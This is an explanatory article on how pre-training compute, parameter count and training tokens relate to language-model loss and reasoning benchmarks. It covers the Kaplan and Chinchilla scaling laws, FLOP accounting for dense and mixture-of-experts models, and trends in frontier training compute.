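# How pre-training compute, model size and training data affect the reasoning of language models

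## Background: model size, training data, loss and tests of reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, adjusting the network to improve its predictions. Three quantities describe the scale of this training: the number of adjustable values in the network, the amount of training text, and the amount of arithmetic required. Researchers have known since 2020, with some precision, how these quantities affect how well the network predicts the next piece of text. They know much less about how the same quantities affect reasoning, which here means working out an answer that no sentence in the training text states.

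### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that dates from 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The transformer uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers (an embedding) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and then transforms each list separately. The last layer converts the result into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the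 end of the text and runs the network again.

A model's parameters are the numbers in its embedding table and in the matrices inside its layers, and N is the number of parameters. Excluding the embedding table, a standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token.

In pre-training, the network processes D tokens, most of them only once. At each token, the training algorithm compares the network's predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The total pre-training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents but does little else reliably. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers, people's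 preferences between answers, or rewards for correct solutions. Post-training can raise reasoning scores a great deal, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of pre-training.

### Loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token in a test document is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the tokens before it. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats per token. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 14 per cent, for the right token. No model can reach a loss of zero, because people's next words are not fully predictable.

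Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct token, not on whether a wrong token ranked above it. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30 per cent. The loss is the same whether the other 70 per cent is spread thinly over thousands of tokens or one wrong token has 40 per cent. But a program that always picks the most likely token will be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

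### Two laws for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law in parameters, tokens and compute, when the other two are not limiting performance. For parameters the law is L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. The exponent is 0.095 for tokens and about 0.050 for compute. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 per cent, but the trends held over many orders of magnitude. At a fixed N, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

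With a given amount of compute C, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training data D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so it is efficient to train a very large model and stop early. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

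Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too big for the text they had read. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final loss with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It reflects the unpredictability of text itself, and no amount of scale removes it.
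- A/N^α is the penalty for finite size. Even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor by this much.
- B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from the formula. With C fixed, raising N means lowering D, so the size penalty shrinks while the training penalty grows. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), and because α and β are similar, the exponent is near one half. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.46 from the formula, 0.50 by picking the best model at each point along many training curves, and 0.49 by training models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets.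 Parameters and tokens should therefore grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model compute-optimal when no other split of the same compute gives a lower loss.

The fitted formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give an optimum of about 20. One of the original authors confirmed that the first fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early.

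Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. With the corrected constants, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.05 and a training penalty of 0.13, giving a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's two penalties are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each, and its predicted loss is 1.97. Training Gopher on one per cent more text would have lowered its predicted loss nearly three times as much as adding one per cent more parameters.

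### Why the two laws disagreed

If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 makes the model about 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 makes it about 32 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the exponents to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been on a shorter schedule. This made short training look worse than it was.

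That turned out to be mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs and two datasets. The table gives the exponent of N after each change. The changes are cumulative, except that the last step returns to a constant learning rate.

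| Change to the method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit was 0.88, which they later adjusted for batch size. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 set-up, warmup lasted so long that small models passed their best stopping point before it finished. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that learning-rate decay explained the discrepancy in the exponent, but it changed the exponent by only about 0.03.

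Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of N. This makes little difference in a big model, but embeddings make up half of a transformer with around 10 million other parameters, and the 2020 study relied heavily on small models. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embeddings, restricted it to the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave 0.49 or 0.74 depending only on which parameters they counted. Their method does not detect the warmup problem, and their own runs are very small. Still, the two groups worked independently and agree that much of the gap came from how parameters were counted.

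The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up well since. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper are ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, and found that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count they use. They also distorted the counts on purpose, and found that adding the same constant to every model's count makes the best ratio change with compute. Leaving out embedding parameters is roughly this kind of error.

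The exact formula is less certain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices of set-up and curve fitting can significantly change a study's conclusions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits laws only to models with one ratio of tokens to parameters, then tests their predictions for models with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla form explained 78 per cent of the variation and Kaplan and colleagues' form 50 per cent, so neither is safe to use that way. *Skaling* (2026) presents a formula that combines features of both laws. On one large collection of runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

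### Compute-optimal and overtrained models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Companies that deploy a model also pay for every answer, and a smaller model costs less per answer. Developers therefore overtrain, which means they choose a model smaller than the compute-optimal one and train it on far more text. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Google's Gemma with 7 billion on 6 trillion. These are about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter, or 14 and 43 times the Chinchilla ratio. Overtraining in this sense does not mean that the model gets worse. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that small models were still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter,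 although the Chinchilla fitting procedure overestimated the gain from extra text at such extremes.

### What counts as a reasoning task

Researchers have no agreed definition of reasoning. In practice, they say a question requires reasoning if a person would need to combine several facts or carry out several steps to answer it, and they use whatever tests are available. These tests differ in how the model has to answer.

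Multiple-choice tests are the oldest group. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 school science questions, usually with four options, for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Its Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that were answered incorrectly by both a search engine and a program that counts which words occur together. One asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears more often near "hardness", a wrong option.

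BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200. Its makers dropped every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). About half of the remaining tasks are algorithmic, such as evaluating Boolean expressions, and the other half concern language (*Watch Your Steps*, 2024). BBH covers a broad range of tasks, including film recommendation, which *Chain of Code* (2023) lists among those that need "semantic reasoning". Some tasks also have shortcuts. In a shape-naming task described in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), three line commands always mean a triangle, so a model can answer correctly without working out any geometry.

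GPQA is much harder. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists in the field scored 65 per cent, while skilled outsiders scored 34 per cent after spending over half an hour on average with web access. Many studies use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

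In math tests, the model writes out a solution step by step, and a program checks the final answer. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains problems from school competitions. Writing out the steps improves results considerably, at least for large models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports its largest gain from written steps on GSM8K, with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In HumanEval, a coding test, the model writes a short Python function from a description, and a program runs the code against a set of tests.

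Researchers can also test reasoning without letting the model write out its steps. For example, they can ask in which country the author of *Don Quixote* was born and require the answer as the next word. The model then has to get from the book to Cervantes and from Cervantes to Spain in a single pass through its layers. Researchers can control for missing knowledge by asking for each fact separately beforehand and counting only the questions where the model gets both facts right.

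Ordinary benchmarks offer no such control, and their scores mix knowledge with reasoning. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 ARC Challenge questions by the kind of knowledge and the kind of reasoning involved. One question asks which element makes up most of the air and requires only recall. Another asks what would have to be true of the Earth if the Sun were larger and requires some physics and an inference. Both count equally toward the score. The original analysis lacked proper definitions of these categories, so Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) wrote them in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* and had ten annotators apply them. When a larger model does better on ARC or GPQA, therefore, it may be reasoning better or may only have stored more science.

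### Accuracy, chance level and pass@k

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25 per cent with four options and practically zero for GSM8K or HumanEval. A score of 40 per cent on a four-option test is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. Scores on small tests are also noisy. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, random guessing will often score anywhere between 19 and 31 per cent.

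For mathematics and code, researchers often let the model try each problem several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the probability that all ten tries fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so pass@10 is about 0.65.

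The formula applies to one problem at a time, so putting the average p for a whole test into it can give the wrong answer. For example, if a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, its average p is 0.5. The formula then gives a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

### Does reasoning follow the loss?

Both founding laws predict pre-training loss, not what a model can do. Porian and colleagues name this as a limitation of the whole approach, including their own work. Reasoning doesn't simply track loss, so a developer can't predict future reasoning scores from the Chinchilla formula alone. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while the loss can follow a smooth curve, some individual tasks improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. On other tasks, researchers have reported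 emergence, in which a score stays near chance and then rises abruptly. Part of the reason for the mismatch is that the loss is an average that weighs every token equally. In a page of mathematics, most tokens are ordinary grammar, but a single digit can decide whether the answer is right.

Small differences in loss can go with large differences in scores. Chinchilla and Gopher are an early example. The predicted difference in loss between them is only about 0.03 nats, but Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0. Chinchilla did worse in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 BIG-Bench tasks it scored 10.7 points higher on average but did worse on four, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. These exceptions could be noise, because this is only one pair of models, trained with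 different optimizers, and the individual subtests are small. Still, it is a little suspicious that so many of the exceptions are tests of logic and mathematics.

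## Counting the computation per token in training and in use

The rule C ≈ 6ND gives a pre-training compute of 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, where a FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or one multiplication. Researchers almost always get such figures from the rule because direct measurement works badly. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes trials of several profilers (programs that count the operations a chip carries out), none of which counted training operations reliably.

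### Two operations per parameter to read, four more to learn

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. For example, a matrix that turns a list of three numbers into a list of two has six parameters. Each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. (Strictly, adding three numbers takes only two additions, but the difference is negligible with thousands of inputs.) That makes 2 FLOPs per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs to process one token. Researchers call this computation the forward pass.

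Chips usually carry out the multiplication and the addition as a single instruction, and some software counts the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two because chip makers do so when they advertise speeds. Mixing the two conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Write one matrix multiplication as Y = XW, where X holds the inputs for a batch of tokens, W holds the parameters and Y holds the outputs. The backward pass starts from the loss and works down through the layers. When it reaches this multiplication it already has G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and it computes two products:

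- XᵀG is the gradient for the parameters. The training algorithm uses it to adjust W.
- GWᵀ is the gradient for the inputs. The layer below needs it as its own G.

Both products involve the same three dimensions as XW, so each takes another 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. The backward pass therefore requires 4N FLOPs per token and training requires 6N, or 6ND over D tokens. If a developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice in D.

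The derivation skips a few small details. The bottom layer doesn't need the second product, since there is nothing below it to adjust. Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but only once per batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on batches of up to 16 million tokens, so the adjustment adds negligible computation per token.

### The count layer by layer

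The table gives a more careful count, one matrix at a time. It follows *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. In the table, d is the model's width, T is the context length (the number of tokens in the text the model is processing) and V is the vocabulary size. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of each layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately, expanding it from d numbers to F and then shrinking it back to d.

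| Part of the model | Parameters | Forward FLOPs per token | Training FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, per layer | 3dF | 6dF | 18dF |
| Attention projections, per layer | 4d² | 8d² | 24d² |
| Attention over the context, per layer | none | 4Td | 12Td |
| Unembedding, once | dV | 2dV | 6dV |
| Embedding table, once | dV | 0 | 0 |

The MLP here has three matrices, two for expanding and one for shrinking, as in most recent models. With F = 4d, it has 12d² parameters. The four attention projection matrices, which prepare the inputs to attention and process its output, add 4d², for a total of 16d² per layer. The figure of 12 × layers × width² comes from older transformers, which had two MLP matrices instead of three. The unembedding, the network's last matrix, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding table adds nothing to the computation count because the model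 only looks up a row in it.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, is a convenient test of the shortcut because Meta published its dimensions. It has 126 layers, a width of 16,384, an MLP inner width of 53,248 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The context length was 8,192 tokens for most of pre-training. Its attention projections are smaller than 4d² because groups of 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) share some of their matrices.

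| Part of Llama 3.1 405B | Parameters (billions) | Training FLOPs per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 329.8 | 1,979 |
| Attention projections | 71.9 | 431 |
| Attention over the context, earlier tokens only | 0 | 101 |
| Unembedding | 2.1 | 13 |
| Embedding table | 2.1 | 0 |
| Total | 405.8 | 2,524 |

The shortcut 6N gives 2,430 billion FLOPs per token, about 4 per cent less than the full count. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, 6ND comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the same training budget.

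In a big model it hardly matters what happens to the vocabulary matrices, but in a small one it matters a lot. Take a model with 8 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,277. The layers contain 25 million parameters (on the older 12d² design), and the embedding table and the unembedding contain 26 million each. The correct N for counting FLOPs is 51 million, because the unembedding does arithmetic and the embedding table doesn't. Leaving out both matrices, as Kaplan and colleagues did, halves the estimate. Counting both raises it by half. (If a model uses one matrix for both jobs, as some do, the plain total is right.)

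*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which trains small networks whose units communicate in pulses, reports that vocabulary matrices made up between 15 and 67 per cent of all parameters. It gives results for all three ways of counting. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) writes the forward computation per token as 2N plus separate terms for context and vocabulary, where N counts only the parameters in the layers. This formula seems the safest choice when fitting a scaling law to models this small.

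### The attention term

The shortcut also omits attention over the context, which involves no parameters. In each layer, attention compares the current token with all T tokens in the context, which takes 2Td FLOPs. It then forms a weighted sum of T lists of d numbers, for another 2Td. Training triples this to 12Td. The matrices in a layer with 16d² parameters cost 96d² in training, so the ratio is

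12Td / 96d² = T / (8d).

This formula counts every pair of tokens in the context. But each token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a causal mask blocks nearly half the pairs, and efficient software skips them. Leaving them out halves the ratio to T/(16d). Kaplan and colleagues also left them out, but their ratio is T/(12d) because they used the older design with 12d² parameters per layer.

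Sources rarely make clear whether they count the whole attention matrix or only the half below the diagonal, and the choice can change a reported figure by more than 10 per cent. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives both versions for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each chip delivered 432 trillion FLOPs per second if the whole matrix is counted, and 385 trillion for the same work if only the lower half is counted.

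At Llama's width and a context of 8,192 tokens, T/(8d) is 6 per cent, or 3 per cent with the masked half left out. The second figure should be 4 per cent for Llama, because its layers have about 12d² parameters instead of 16d². *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored attention on the grounds that it was typically under 10 per cent of the total. That was reasonable for wide models with short contexts, but less so for the smallest models in the 2020 scaling study. Some of those had a width of 128 and a context of 1,024, so attention adds two thirds to the computation in their layers' matrices.

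The attention term also matters for long text. Near the end of pre-training, Meta lengthened Llama's context to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens. It waited until then because the computation for attention grows with the square of the context length. At the full length, attention adds 67 per cent to the computation per token. Even if all 800 billion tokens had been processed at that length, attention would have added only about 3 per cent to 6ND over the whole run.

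*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, replaces 6ND with a layer-by-layer count at a context of 4,096 tokens and gets 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. For 15 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. So for large models at ordinary context lengths, 6ND underestimates training compute by about 4 to 8 per cent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in this field.

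Some current models seem to avoid the full quadratic growth in computation. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long several models took to start answering as their prompts grew longer. The delay curved upwards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, as expected with full attention, but stayed close to a straight line for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Neither company has published its design, and response times are indirect evidence, but they suggest that Claude relies much less on full attention when processing long contexts. If so, 4Td would overstate the computation it uses.

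### Generating text, and when use overtakes training

Once trained, a model runs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOPs for each token in the prompt and the answer. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, takes about 8.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

This calculation assumes that the model doesn't process the earlier text again for each new token. Software stores the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so only the new token goes through the layers. The new token still has to attend to everything before it, which adds 5 per cent to the total computation over a trace of 10,000 tokens. At a context of about 98,000 tokens, attention in Llama takes as much computation as all the model's matrices together, so each token requires twice the standard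 figure.

A single answer is trivially cheap next to training. Llama's training run used as much compute as 4.7 billion traces of 10,000 tokens. But developers pay for training once and for use every day. If U is the number of tokens the model processes in use, the two costs are equal when

2NU = 6ND, so U = 3D.

Training takes about 6N operations per token and use takes about 2N, so a model of any size has used more compute in service than in pre-training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Llama, that is 47 trillion tokens. A service that handled a billion requests of 10,000 tokens a day would process that many in under five days. Long contexts shorten this time because they raise the computation per token above 2N.

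The comparison leaves out the failed runs and experiments before a final training run, so the developer's true break-even point is later. Still, use probably accounts for a growing share of the computation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply them is growing three- to fourfold. Because the computation per token in use is proportional to N, long answers and repeated attempts strengthen the case for overtraining.

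### Mixture-of-experts models

The discussion so far assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in each layer with many MLPs, called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the FLOPs per token depend on the number of active parameters, meaning the ones the model uses for that token.

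DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each token passes through 8 chosen experts and one shared by all tokens. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. This is less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's total, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) plots forward FLOPs against total parameters for well-known models. The dense models lie along the line 2N, and the mixture-of-experts models fall far below it.

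Putting the total parameter count into the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. An error like that can have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that, under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs carries systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the authorities. DeepSeek-V3 is well under that threshold, but using its total parameter count would put it well over.

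The 6N shortcut is a little less accurate for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 uses about 250 billion FLOPs per training token at a context length of 4,096, while 6 × 37 billion active parameters gives 222 billion. For Llama 3.1 405B, they give 2,448 billion, which is within 1 per cent of 6N. Most of the difference for DeepSeek-V3 is probably due to attention, which takes the same amount of computation however few experts the router picks, and so makes up a larger share of a smaller total.

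The ratio of tokens to parameters also becomes ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, but 400 per active parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the first figure, notes that it is close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20, and concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the older scaling laws. However, the two ratios are close only if one counts all parameters rather than just the active ones.

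## How compute, parameters and tokens have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold over the period.

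These figures count all the computation in the run that produced a released model, including post-training, which was a tiny share of the total until late 2024 but no longer is.

### How Epoch AI measures the growth

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,000 AI models. It takes a model's training compute from the developer's own publication where it can. Otherwise it estimates the compute from the model's design and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. To find the growth rate, its researchers use only the models that ranked among the top five or ten by compute at release. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, then repeat the fit on random resamples of the models to get an interval for the growth rate.

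Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of the top ten language models grew by a factor of 5.0 a year from mid-2020 to May 2024, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Growth was faster before 2020, probably because language models started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

To check their growth rate, the researchers extrapolated from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOPs in May 2020. At fourfold growth a year, compute would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and at fivefold growth it would have reached 3 × 10²⁵. Their estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test because the data used to calculate the growth rate included GPT-4.

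The estimates for single models can be far off. Epoch AI labels each one as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 3 equals eight months of growth and a factor of 30 about two years. Random errors mostly average out over dozens of models, but the newest models are the least documented, and errors in their estimates could skew the overall growth rate.

### The largest known run

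In July 2026, Epoch AI named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. xAI released the model in July 2025. Its training used roughly 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's, an average growth of 4.2 times a year between the two models.

OpenAI has probably passed it since. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. The GPUs were Nvidia Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no figures for FLOPs, parameters or tokens.

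The number of chips allows a rough estimate of the run's total compute. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, the total would be 9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If they ran for six months in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, it would be 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range or somewhat outside it.

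Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, at the top of the range. So the trend may have slowed a little, but outsiders can't tell. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says it has limited data on closed models since early 2025. A larger run may already be under way. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 stock market filing in which SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said that Grok 5 was in training at its Colossus II data centre.

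### What developers have disclosed

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish parameter and token counts. The table lists five of these models and, for comparison, four closed ones. The counts for the open-weight models come from their developers, as do those for GPT-3 (OpenAI) and Chinchilla (DeepMind). In those rows, training compute (C) is estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's reported figure for Llama matches this estimate.

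| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | C (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – | 2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate, all training) |
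| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 | 22 | 36 | 153 | 1,640 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,040 | 32 | 15.5 | 15 | 484 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 3,000 | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ (Epoch AI's estimate, all training) |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 38 | 713 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

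Qwen3 comes from Alibaba, Kimi K2 from Moonshot and GLM-5 from Z.ai, all Chinese companies. Grok 4's parameter count comes from Elon Musk, who said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

Most of the early growth in compute came from training on more text. Llama 3.1 405B used 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. It had only 2.3 times as many parameters, but Meta trained it on 52 times as many tokens. Part of this increase in tokens followed from the Chinchilla paper, which found that earlier large models had been trained on too few tokens for their size. Token counts have risen more slowly since 2024. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, a little over twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

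Total parameters have grown unevenly. Chinchilla was smaller than GPT-3, and Kimi K2 has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3, which came out a few months earlier. Active parameters have fallen in the open-weight models, from 405 billion in Llama to between 22 and 40 billion in the four mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 therefore uses less than a tenth as much compute per token as Llama to answer a question.

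Compute also fell, with each of the four mixture-of-experts models using less than a fifth of Llama's pre-training compute. Grok 4's total compute is more than 70 times GLM-5's. Researchers can study the open-weight models in detail, but can't infer much from them about how much compute the largest closed models use.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of 3.6 times a year. This is slightly below the 4.2 times measured directly, because developers don't publish all three quantities for every model.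 Developers may also have used their chips more fully, but only 22 models had data on this.

Better chips offset only a small part of the cost of increasing training compute. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year.

### How long a run can last

Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in compute, but they can't do so for much longer. Epoch AI examined 38 language models and found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs much longer than nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and training methods.

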